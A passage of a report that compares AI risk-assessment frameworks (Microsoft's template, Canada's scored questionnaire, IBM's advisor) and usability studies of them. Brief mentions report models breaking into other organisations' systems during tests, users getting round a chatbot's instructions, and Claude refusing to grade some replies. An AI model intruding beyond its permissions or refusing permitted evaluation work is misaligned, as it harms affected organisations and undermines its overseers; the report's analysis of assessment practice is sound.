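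Microsoft also has the team look for differences between groups of people within a single use. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from those with scheduled operations, because the model may predict less accurately for people whose medical history is missing. The prompts for identifying harms follow Microsoft's ethical principles, such as fairness and transparency, so the team considers how each principle applies to particular people and a particular use.

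Teams also list *unsupported uses*, meaning foreseeable uses that they have not designed or tested the system for. For example, an insurer might use a predicted length of hospital stay to refuse payment for any days beyond it. None of IBM's 13 questions directly covers unsupported uses.

The template is weaker on the model itself. Microsoft published it in June 2022, before most companies were building on other developers' language models. It requires only a brief mention of a model from another system and has nothing like B1 to B4 for finding out what that model's developer did. For a platform that could serve many purposes, the guide lets the team work through one or a few example uses. That is reasonable for a developer, but a customer whose use isn't among the examples still has to make its own assessment.

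### A completed assessment from New Zealand

Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, used Microsoft's template in 2024 to assess GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answered questions using information from government websites (Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*). GovGPT is similar enough to the visitor-centre chatbot to compare the two.

The chatbot's team listed only one intended use, searching for public information. This covered anyone in New Zealand looking for answers on government websites, including researchers and public servants. Following Microsoft's guide would probably mean dividing this into several uses. A researcher can check a wrong answer about a policy, but a business owner who gets a wrong answer about a grant might never apply. Although one of the chatbot's ready-made questions was about the benefits a business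 owner could claim, the team answered "No" when asked whether use or misuse could affect someone's access to services or opportunities. It reasoned that the chatbot's replies were not advice and that people should check them against the sources.

The team also rated the setting as "simple", which Microsoft intends for static settings with limited input and few surprises, such as a controlled research environment. GovGPT was planned for a public website, where people could type anything in many languages.

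Whitman and colleagues recognised that users might get round the chatbot's instructions and make it produce harmful or false statements, but their final table of harms lists only biased information. Under the template, they should have included any serious effects of misuse there. The answer to each of IBM's A6 to A8 would have been yes, so prompt injection would have gone to the reviewers as a potential risk.

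Microsoft's template led the team to consider people who don't appear in IBM's published questions. The fairness section covers people who don't speak English and people with learning disabilities, who might need spoken answers.

This is only one assessment, and it may be a draft, because it contains a placeholder where a list of languages should be. The agency also withheld the team's list of harms to each group from the released document. Still, the assessment illustrates that answering the questions separately for each use has little effect if the team defines one use broadly enough to include everybody.

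### Microsoft's new approach

Microsoft has since rebuilt the internal standard that the template was written for. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new standard has separate requirements for models, for platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications, and it distinguishes between developing AI and deploying it. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as when an AI agent can take actions or a chatbot has open-ended personal conversations. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated process directs them to the relevant requirements.

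Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the company has to look beyond any single model or application because systems can now remember earlier interactions, use tools and act for their users. Scale is probably another reason for the short routing questions, since Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. It also gave more than 450 cases a closer review because of how people might use or misuse them, so intended use still determines which systems get the most attention.

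Like IBM's design, the new standard separates the model from the application. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes a drawback of this separation. When organisations assess models, systems and algorithms separately, people who want to understand one specific use have to reassemble the information from several documents. IBM's combined questionnaire and final review are meant to bring that information together, but C1 alone can't do so for a complicated project.

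An organisation could combine the two designs by keeping IBM's questions about the model, which it can reuse, and replacing A3 with Microsoft's table of affected people, benefits and harms. For the visitor centre, this would add perhaps an hour's discussion about children, foreign tourists and staff. An organisation with 25 uses would need 25 such discussions, so it might reserve the full table for uses that affect someone's job, money, health or rights.

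## Turning answers into a risk rating

Once a questionnaire is complete, the organisation still has to work out which risks the answers point to, how serious they are and whether the project can go ahead. It can apply logical conditions to the answers, add up scores, or leave the rating to the judgement of a person or a language model. The same answers can lead to different decisions depending on the method.

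### Logical conditions

Piorkowski and colleagues use logical conditions. If "yes" counts as true, two of the rules behind their 13 questions look like this:

- *Prompt injection* is a potential risk if A6 and A7 and A8: in short, malicious outsiders could send input and see the output.
- *Toxic output* is a potential risk if not B1, or if B2 and not B3: nobody screened the training data for abusive content, or somebody found such content and left it in.

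Good answers elsewhere can't cancel a warning. A chatbot with excellent privacy protection still gets its warning about prompt injection.

However, these rules list risks without rating them, so a company with 30 warnings still has to decide which to deal with first. A rule that needs three yes answers is also easy to miss by accident, since one wrong no stops it from triggering. If a project owner answers each question correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

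### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Scores can both sort and rank projects. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any automated system that makes, or helps officials make, administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the safeguards that reduce risk.

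The last column of this table contains invented scores for a system that uses a language model to assess applications for a disability benefit.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, people served, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 9 |
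| Algorithm | Secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as health, benefits or hiring | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment; how long they last | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, bias, security classification | 16 | 55 | 20 |
| Raw impact score | | 65 | 169 | 98 |

Many of the impact questions have four possible answers, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Departments must also explain their choice.

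The mitigation score is out of 77 points: 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the maximum, or 62 points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Below that threshold, safeguards have no effect on the impact score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw impact score, determines which of four levels the project falls into.

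The level determines the department's duties under a separate directive, which the Government of Canada amended on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The duties below come from a draft of the amendments, its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who approves it |
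|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | The system may; staff can override it | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | The system may; staff can override it | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person | At least one | Deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A person | At least two | Treasury Board |

Under the draft, departments must, at every level, tell people that they use an automated system and publish a general explanation of how it works. From Level II up, they must also explain the decision to anyone they refuse a benefit and assess how the project might affect different groups. From Level III up, staff training must be recurring. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

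A department completes the assessment when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into use, then publishes the final result. This is an advantage over private reviews because outsiders can see the answers and dispute them. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress and has revised its scoring, so outsiders need to check which version produced a score.

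### How safeguards can offset a severe harm

The benefit system scored 42 of the 52 points for impact, because a wrong refusal could leave a disabled person without an income for months. Its raw score of 98 is 58 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III.

Suppose the department then earns 62 points for mitigation. It deducts 15 per cent of 98, or 14.7 points, leaving 83.3. That is 49 per cent of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II. A wrong refusal would do as much damage as before, but a person no longer has to make the final decision, and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system instead of the deputy head. With 61 points, the system would have stayed at Level III.

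The safeguards that earn the deduction also don't have to address the harm that caused the high score. Audit trails, privacy measures and data checks all count, though some would do little for an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses. A department that consulted nobody could still earn all 67 points for its other measures, which is 87 per cent of the maximum and above the threshold.

The deduction can move a project down by only one level, and only if the raw score is close enough to a boundary. Rewarding safeguards also gives departments a reason to adopt them early. But the affected range is wide at the top of the scale, where a project with a raw score from 76 to 88 per cent can drop from Level IV to Level III, which removes the need for the Treasury Board's approval.

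Even without the deduction, adding scores dilutes the effect of severe harms on the rating. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would reach 31 per cent, or Level II. Such a system is unlikely in practice, but it shows how much the rating depends on the other areas. The data questions carry more points in total than the impact questions.

One remedy is to combine scores with a logical condition. For example, a "very high" impact that is also irreversible could put a project at Level III or above, whatever its total score. Australia's assessment tool already works similarly: a single risk rated above low triggers a fuller review.

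### Judgement by a person

A reviewer can notice things that no rule covers, such as two modest risks that would be serious together. But it is difficult to explain the judgement to others in a form they can compare with other judgements.

Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, proposed a standard report for this purpose. They worked at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Someone knowledgeable reads whatever exists about a system, including research papers, marketing material and independent tests, and considers what could go wrong under any use, intended or not. The report sorts the risks into nine categories:

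- abuse and misuse
- compliance
- environmental and societal impact
- explainability and transparency
- fairness and bias
- long-term and existential risk
- performance and robustness
- privacy
- security

A summary table records which categories apply and whether the developer has done anything about each. The report also lists test results and checks the system against eight standards and laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. Sherman and Eisenberg used public information to write profiles of five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

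The paper considers two obvious ways to summarise each profile as a number and finds faults with both. Counting risks treats them all as equally likely and equally harmful. In the paper's example, a remote risk that a language model learns to acquire resources for itself would count as much as an immediate risk that it applies racial stereotypes in hiring. Scoring each risk by probability and impact avoids this, but without data on actual harms, the weights reflect the scorer's own biases. Weights also go out of date. By autumn 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so anyone who had given autonomous misbehaviour a low weight in 2024 would have had to reconsider it.

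Sherman and Eisenberg chose the yes-or-no table as the more conservative option, but it has the same fault they identified in counting. A tick for mitigation means only that the developer has done something to reduce a risk, compared with a model trained purely for performance. A filter that stops 5 per cent of abusive replies would get the same tick as one that stops 95 per cent.

The result also depends on who writes the profile. An outsider can include facts that would embarrass the developer, but the developer knows about its unpublished tests. Sherman and Eisenberg recommend involving several people with different views of risk, which is sensible but makes each profile more expensive.

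### IBM's Usage Governance Advisor

IBM's prototype hands much of this judgement to a language model. Daly and colleagues designed the Usage Governance Advisor for AI developers and risk officers, who start by typing a short statement of intent, such as the one for the medical chatbot. The software then works through these steps:

1. It drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies the technical task, such as generation or summarisation. The user checks the task and can change it.
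2. A language model links the answers to risks in IBM's AI Risk Atlas and judges whether each answer makes a risk greater or smaller. A description of human oversight, for example, might reduce some risks.
3. The language model rates the severity of each risk as high, medium or low.
4. The software recommends models, using test results and the company's own policy on which risks matter most.
5. It runs further tests on the chosen model and suggests safeguards. The user can mark a risk as resolved only after putting the safeguard in place and recording how well it worked.

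In Daly and colleagues' published example of the third step, the language model receives the question "Does the context include personal information?", the answer "Yes", a description of the risk and a risk score of 52 per cent. It outputs a rating of medium, with the explanation that 52 per cent indicates a moderate level.

The question behind this rating is about the context in which the company will use the model, but the risk description is about personal information in the data used to train or fine-tune it. The language model wrongly treats the question as being about training data too. A patient typing symptoms into a chatbot creates a different privacy risk from a medical record in the training data, and the two need different safeguards.

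The 52 per cent is an average of test scores that the software has put on a common scale, not the chance that the model will leak something. Two tests that each scored 52 would produce this average, as would one that scored 4 and another that scored 100. The instructions to the language model don't define which scores count as medium.

The language model's output includes the caveat that the kind of personal information involved is unknown and could make the risk more severe, but it still rates the risk as medium. A human reviewer could have found out whether "yes" meant first names or psychiatric diagnoses before rating the risk.

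To recommend a model, the software converts each test result to +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the model did better than, about as well as or worse than a set of reference models. The company's policy then determines how much weight each result gets. The conversion makes different tests comparable, but a model can be better than the reference models and still not be good enough. For example, if the reference models invent facts in 10 per cent of medical answers, a model that does so in 7 per cent might earn +1.

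### What IBM tested

Daly and colleagues tested the draft answers on 42 statements of intent. A language model wrote these statements and the matching answers, and people checked the answers. The software used a small IBM model from 2024.

| Type of question | Accuracy without worked examples | Accuracy with worked examples | Accuracy when the user picks from several suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
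| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | Not tested |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

The worked examples helped. The last column counts a draft as correct if the right answer was among the suggestions, which assumes that the user would recognise it. Even with worked examples, about one in five yes-or-no answers was wrong. At that rate, a rule that depends on three such answers would have all of them right only about 53 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors and no correction by the user.

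A current model would probably do better. But statements written by a language model may be tidier than those of a busy project owner.

The other test measured how well the software extracts facts from developers' documents. Daly and colleagues compared its output with a list they had made by hand from a single model card. With strict matching, one version found 48 per cent of the facts on the list, and only 17 per cent of what it extracted counted as correct. These figures rose to 88 and 77 per cent when a second language model matched facts by meaning rather than wording. That second model was right only about 80 per cent of the time, so part of the improvement may not be real.

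The paper does not test the severity ratings, the links between answers and risks, or the recommended models, although these steps most affect the decision. A company could test them by having several experienced reviewers rate the same projects independently, then checking whether the software's ratings differ from the reviewers' ratings more often than the reviewers' ratings differ from one another.

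### When an answer is missing

Developers leave many questions unanswered, so the rule for scoring missing answers can affect a rating as much as the answers do. "Not found in the documentation" might mean that the developer never screened its data, that it screened the data without saying so, or that the data scientist overlooked the right page.

Suppose a company is comparing the risk of toxic output from three models. One developer removed abusive text from its training data, another found some and left it in, and the third has published nothing on the subject.

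| Rule for missing answers | Text removed | Text left in | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No warning | Warning | Warning |
| Ignore | No warning | Warning | No warning |
| Score as neutral | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Escalate | No warning | Warning | Question to the developer or a test, then a decision |

Piorkowski and colleagues favour flagging, which is cautious and gives developers a reason to publish. But if warnings are frequent, reviewers may start to dismiss them.

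Ignoring an unanswered question gives a developer that stays silent the same result as a careful one, and a better result than one that admits a problem. Canada's assessment comes close to this. Under its instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it also means that an unknown risk gets the lowest score. An older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays "Impact Level: 1" before anyone has answered a question.

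In the disability benefit example, suppose 16 of the 98 points come from questions about the algorithm and data that only the vendor can answer. If the vendor refuses, the raw score falls to 82, or 49 per cent, and the system drops from Level III to Level II. The missing answers have lowered the level, just as 62 points of safeguards did. The 2025 wording partly addresses this problem by adding an "Unsure" option to the questions on whether the training data is biased or unrepresentative, and it requires officials who choose that option to explain why. A department could also calculate the score twice, once with the lowest possible value for each unknown answer and once with the highest. Reporting the result as "Level II or III, depending on what the vendor tells us" would show the approving official what to find out.

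IBM's Advisor scores "not known" as 0, halfway between "known and acceptable" and "known and unacceptable". A developer that discloses using data under a licence the company rejects therefore scores worse than one that discloses nothing about its data. The design by Piorkowski and colleagues treats undisclosed information differently, although Michael Hind co-authored both.

Besides giving a neutral score, the Advisor can identify missing information and may prompt the user to run a benchmark or contact the vendor, as Daly and colleagues describe in a shorter 2025 paper. Escalation of this kind is the best of the four rules for any risk that could change the decision, because it can fill the gap with evidence. But it takes time, and a vendor may never reply, so the company needs a deadline, a named person to chase the answer and a rule for what happens if none arrives. Flagging the risk would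 be a reasonable default.

### Toxic content and the EU form

The EU AI Act's documentation form mostly does not fill these gaps for IBM's questions about toxic content.

| IBM's question | Nearest field in the EU form | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| B1. Did anyone screen the training data for hateful, abusive or aggressive content? | Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources | Authorities, on request |
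| B2. Did the data contain any? | None | Nobody |
| B3. Did anyone remove it? | General description of how the developer processed the data | Integrators; authorities on request |
| B4. How did they remove it? | General description of how the developer processed the data | Integrators; authorities on request |

The field on unsuitable sources in the *Model Documentation Form* is the closest match. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data. Much abusive language is legal, so a developer might not mention it even to the authorities.

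The form's field for a general description of data processing uses filtering out irrelevant material, such as advertisements, as its example of cleaning. A developer could mention abusive text there, but could also complete the field truthfully without mentioning it.

An integrator's data scientist could therefore read a complete form from a compliant developer and still answer "Not found in the documentation" to all four questions. If the integrator flags missing answers, the resulting warning about toxic output would be due more to the EU's confidentiality rules than to any difference between the models.

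The integrator can make up for some missing answers by testing the model's replies. But testing wouldn't reveal whether the developer had a licence for its training data, so the integrator would have to escalate that question to the developer or accept the uncertainty.

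## How well people can use these frameworks

A questionnaire may cover every relevant risk and still fail because the people completing it run out of time or misunderstand the questions. Researchers can test usability by measuring how long an assessment takes, whether respondents know the answers, whether two assessors reach the same result, whether people find risks they would otherwise have missed, and whether the result changes a decision. Most studies measure only one or two of these, usually with small groups and invented tasks.

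### Months of waiting

The largest set of figures on how long assessments take comes from ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), for which the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who assess their organisations' suppliers. ProcessUnity sells software for this work, so it has an interest in showing that the work goes badly. The survey covers data and security risks from suppliers of all kinds, so AI questionnaires may take more or less time than its figures suggest.

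Sixty-three per cent of respondents said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours, and 60 per cent said it takes at least four months from start to finish. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for vendors, because 60 per cent also said vendors take at least four months to answer a questionnaire.

Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, a summary of the same survey, reports that on average 27 per cent of suppliers do not respond to questionnaires and that 43 per cent of responses need follow-up or corrective work. Of 100 questionnaires sent, about 42 would come back needing nothing further. The average organisation in the survey has 2,643 suppliers and assesses 36 per cent of them, or roughly 950. At 40 hours each, one round of assessments would occupy more than 20 people for a year.

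Lee and colleagues tried out their question bank in 90-minute interviews, which were quick by comparison, but the researchers had chosen the questions and the project teams had agreed to take part.

### What staff know about the rules

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one large industrial company as they classified their own AI systems under the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. The employees used an online questionnaire whose later questions depended on earlier answers. Eleven worked through it while researchers watched, and the other 67 used an improved version alone.

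Twenty-one of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the one about whether other EU product laws required an outside body to check the system. To answer it, an employee has to know whether any of 20 laws applies and what procedure that law prescribes. Most engineers have no reason to know this, so clearer wording could give only limited help.

Wording caused other mistakes. When asked whether their system was intended for any prohibited practice, several of the 11 observed employees considered how somebody might misuse it and chose the wrong category. Yet in a later survey of the group, only a quarter of respondents agreed that wording had made the questions difficult. The researchers had sometimes explained a question during the sessions, which may have hidden the problem. People can also misread a question without noticing, so a satisfaction survey is a poor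 way to find bad wording.

Employees were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. This supports describing the system's intended use before answering the other questions. It also suggests that a general office assistant, which staff may use for dozens of things, will be harder to assess than a tool that reads invoices. The study focused on how people used the questionnaire and does not show how many of the 67 chose the right category.

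### What vendors write

Vendors usually know more about their products than buyers do, but have less reason to be frank about them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments send to AI vendors. More than 300 public bodies use the form. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), and the team interviewed 19 people at vendors and government agencies.

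Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it should not be used, and 16 of the 39 forms earned full marks for this. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some vendors answered the performance question with sales claims, such as a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time it takes to write a report.

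The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition behind the form publishes many of the completed copies in a searchable register, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. They also worry that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything they tell a government. Many vendors build on another company's foundation model and don't know what data it was trained on, so a stricter form would do little to get that information from them.

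Buyers contribute to the problem too. One city finance specialist in the study reported caring only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues note that an earlier interview study, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), found that agencies struggle to interpret vendors' answers.

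They recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests for the evaluation. In one case, an agency told a vendor to do its best and promised not to treat the form as a trap, and the vendor gave an imperfect but useful answer. This approach requires time for follow-up questions, which a town with one IT manager and 30 suppliers may not have.

### Whether buyers believe the answers

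No independent survey appears to have measured how much buyers trust what vendors write in AI questionnaires. The closest evidence is the Ponemon Institute survey, in which 51 per cent of respondents said their organisations use vendors' own documents on practices and policies to assess risk, and 45 per cent said they use independent ratings of a vendor's security. Buyers may use vendors' documents without trusting them if they have nothing better.

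In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents were highly confident in what buyers can see of their suppliers' suppliers, and 38 per cent had little or no confidence. Those indirect suppliers include the developers of models inside purchased products, so the part of the chain buyers are least confident about may hold most of the information about training.

Confidence in the assessments seems poorly supported. Fifty-three per cent of respondents considered their assessments effective, but only 49 per cent of organisations measured effectiveness. Among those that did, a common measure was the number of assessments completed. In the same survey, 90 per cent of organisations reported at least one security incident caused by a supplier in the past year, though there might have been more incidents without the questionnaires.

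### When two assessors disagree

Raw agreement between assessors can be misleading. If two people each rate 90 of 100 risks "low" and the other 10 "high", they would agree on about 82 even if they chose at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 85, that is only slightly better than chance. Measures such as *kappa* correct for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, here (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

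Studies of AI assessment have produced very different scores, depending on what the assessors had to judge. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with AI research backgrounds scored how much published evaluations reported about social impacts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool for identifying harms, researchers judged how likely and severe each harm would be.

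| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | What a document reports | Same score in 85% of cases; 0.75 and 0.83 after correcting for chance |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Strength of a control, from 0 to 3 | Same score in 60% of cases, within one point in 97%; 0.58 or 0.73 after correction, depending on how heavily large gaps count |
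| *Beyond the Mandate* | 21 details of each threat, from which a formula gave a severity band | Matched the original rater's band in 92.5% of cases, without correction |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of a harm | 0.14 after correction |
| *Farsight* | Severity of a harm | 0.09 after correction |

The studies used different statistics and materials, so small gaps between the scores mean little. The gap between the first row and the last two is large enough to matter. People can agree fairly well on whether a vendor has reported an error rate for women and men, but much less on how badly a wrong rejection would hurt an applicant, even when all the raters work on responsible AI, as they did in *Farsight*.

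In some frameworks, such as Australia's assessment tool, a single rating can decide what happens next. If two officials agree on severity hardly more often than chance, the same project could get a full review in one office and none in another.

Asking narrower questions may help people use these frameworks. Raters in *Beyond the Mandate* practised on two examples, then answered specific questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. But a flaw in payment software is easier to define than harm to a job applicant, and the formula can give everyone the same wrong rating.

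Better evidence also helps assessors agree. The two assessors of security controls disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but they couldn't inspect any evidence that it was in use. In one case, the documentation mentioned a scan for known software flaws, but the scan didn't run automatically before each release. After discussion, they gave such cases the lower score. A buyer could adopt the same rule for vendors' answers.

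### Finding more harms

*Farsight* is a tool for people writing prompts to build an AI feature. While they work, it shows possible uses of the feature, people it could affect and how it could harm each of them. A language model writes most of these entries. The tool also links to news reports of past incidents. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the interactive diagram in which users can generate more entries.

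The study involved 42 people at Google, most of whom had limited experience of responsible AI. Each person first listed, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. Groups of 14 then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide on a different feature. Finally, each person listed harms unaided again, for an article summariser. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3 more. The guide, which combined Microsoft's advice with a list of 20 kinds of harm, made almost no difference.

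This is good evidence that the tool taught people something, because they took the final test without it. Many first considered how the feature could malfunction and later considered who would use it and for what. But the test came minutes after the lesson, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a month.

The raters found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of the harms people listed, which the study interprets as a sign that quality did not fall. But agreement between raters was as low as 0.14 and 0.09, so the ratings could easily have missed a real change. A longer list could therefore contain more serious harms or just more harms for a reviewer to read.

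The other well-tested tool, RiskRAG, drafts the risk sections of model cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that only 14 per cent mentioned risks. Of those, 96 per cent had copied the text from another card. To draft a better section, RiskRAG finds the cards of similar models and reports of related incidents, then has a language model rewrite the risks in a standard form and match each to likely uses and safeguards. It ranks risks higher if they affect more of those uses or have already harmed someone.

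Rao and colleagues checked the drafts against the risks listed on popular, carefully written cards. Using ten similar cards, RiskRAG recovered 75 per cent of the listed risks, but only 20 per cent of what it produced matched the list. The researchers reviewed the output for ten models and judged most of the extra risks relevant, so the 20 per cent figure partly reflects gaps in the original cards. Repetition in the output also lowered it. RiskRAG used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a current model might remove duplicates better.

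In a first user study, 50 developers, all men in the United States, read a RiskRAG report on one model and an ordinary model card on another. They used each document to write to an imaginary manager, asking to use the model to rank or filter job applicants. They rated RiskRAG 4.5 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks and the card 3.4, and 74 per cent preferred RiskRAG. Their ratings of the two documents' relevance to the hiring task did not differ significantly. This is a little disappointing for a tool designed to relate risks to uses, although the cards had already scored 4.0.

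### Changing a decision

The second RiskRAG study is more useful to a buyer, because participants had to choose a model. The 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each picked one of two similar models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to write subtitles. After reading about a real incident and seeing a risk report, they could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary model cards.

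| Group | Changed their choice with RiskRAG | Changed their choice with ordinary cards | Preferred RiskRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 82% | 76% | 58% |
| Designers | 70% | 62% | 63% |

Among developers, the difference was two people out of 38. Most participants changed their choice whichever report they read, perhaps because both versions of the task included an alarming incident, such as software that had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. The researchers had also chosen the models to be similar in quality, so switching wasn't necessarily an improvement.

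RiskRAG had a clearer effect on the reasons people gave. Three of the paper's authors scored the written explanations and found that developers and designers named more risks and weighed them better after reading the RiskRAG reports. The improvement for media professionals was not statistically significant. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues attribute to more careful thought, but the difference between the two reports was not significant. A less confident buyer might order a test, or might sign anyway despite feeling uneasy.

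Research on templates has not yet examined how they affect decisions. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* describes a template that researchers revised through five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, most of them at or recruited through one technology company. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts then compared a report in the new format with a conventional one, both about an app that assists people in meetings. They found the new report more complete and broader, but rated both as equally easy for people in different jobs.

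The participants judged a finished report. Two members of the app's team had answered 32 prompts, and the researchers had arranged their answers in the template. The study therefore shows that people liked reading the result, but gives little evidence of whether a busy project owner could produce it alone. One compliance expert thought the biggest challenge would be finding teams with the skills to complete the assessment.

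### How to ask the questions

Most designers of questionnaires face the same choices, and few have compared the alternatives directly.

| Design choice | Benefit | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split questions by role | People answer what they know | Someone has to combine the answers and notice gaps | No comparison with a single form |
| Branching | Respondents skip irrelevant questions | One wrong answer can hide an important question | Tried with 78 employees, without a comparison |
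| Explanations and examples | Fewer misunderstandings | More to read and keep up to date | Heavily used; effect on accuracy unmeasured |
| Yes-or-no answers | Quick to complete and compare | Easy to tick without checking | No direct comparison with free text |
| Free-text answers | Room for details nobody asked about | Vague replies that take time to read | 39 vendor forms, many with little detail |
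| Required evidence | Reviewers can check the claim | More work, and possible disputes over secrecy | Two assessors disagreed most where it was missing |
| Drafted answers | No blank page; more risks to consider | Errors that look finished | Two user studies, neither on completing a buyer's form |

The main reason to split questions by role, as Piorkowski and colleagues do, is that nobody in a supply chain knows everything. The GovAI forms indirectly support this approach, because vendors did worst on questions about models, which other companies had often trained. Some vendors suggested adding standard entries for popular foundation models, which would save vendors from each having to guess about the same model.

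Branching is most useful when the early questions are easy and the most serious ones come before any branch. The Association of Corporate Counsel's template does not put its most serious questions before the first branch.

Schnitzer and colleagues recorded what their 67 unobserved users clicked on. Users opened definitions and examples most often. Only six used the button for an expert's contact details, yet users rated access to an expert as the most helpful support. These ratings varied widely, probably because only people who are stuck need an expert. Since so few users sought one, an organisation could offer expert help to everyone without taking much of the experts' time. Links to the text of the law were less useful than plain examples.

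Yes-or-no questions and free text work better together. In the same study, employees liked being able to explain an uncertain answer in their own words, even though the explanation didn't affect the result. For the CV-screening tool, an employer could ask "Have you compared rejection rates for women and men?" and provide a box for the rates, the number of CVs and the date of the test. A vendor without results could use the box to explain why. The employer could also sort 20 vendors by their yes-or-no answers before reading the details.

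Requiring evidence asks the most of vendors, and a small buyer may get no reply, so it makes sense to require it only for answers that could change the decision. Documents also go out of date. Drawing on experience as a practitioner, Patel argues in *How to Govern Externally Provided AI* that a questionnaire captures one moment, while vendors keep adding AI features to products the buyer has already approved. He recommends testing before signing and putting measurable performance levels in the contract.

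### Do drafted answers save effort?

Six of the 13 people who evaluated the co-designed template asked for tools that would fill it in. The paper on the template predicts that such tools would make the work easier and reduce mistakes. It also reports that people learn to think differently about AI by working through the template, which they may not do if they only approve a draft that a tool has written.

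*Farsight* gives some reason for optimism. Its users often stopped to work out why the language model had suggested a harm, judged whether it was likely, and then thought of other harms. When the model suggested that a personnel department might use a filter for toxic comments to screen job applicants, one participant pointed out that this could undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. But the participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, who had asked them to choose the harms they would report to a manager. Busy employees working to a deadline may behave differently.

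There is little evidence on how much effort these frameworks take to use. RiskRAG had no significant effect on how long people took to choose a model, and that study timed people reading reports, not writing them. IBM tested whether the answers drafted by its Usage Governance Advisor were correct, but did not measure how long people would need to check them.

Language models have become better at related work. In *LITMUS* (2026), GPT-4o labelled evidence about the risks of particular uses, and agreed with people about relevance less often than people agreed with one another. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded other models' replies, and agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Claude refused to grade 12 replies. Grading a reply against written criteria is easier than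 stating whether strangers can reach a company's chatbot, because the criteria and the reply contain everything the grader needs.

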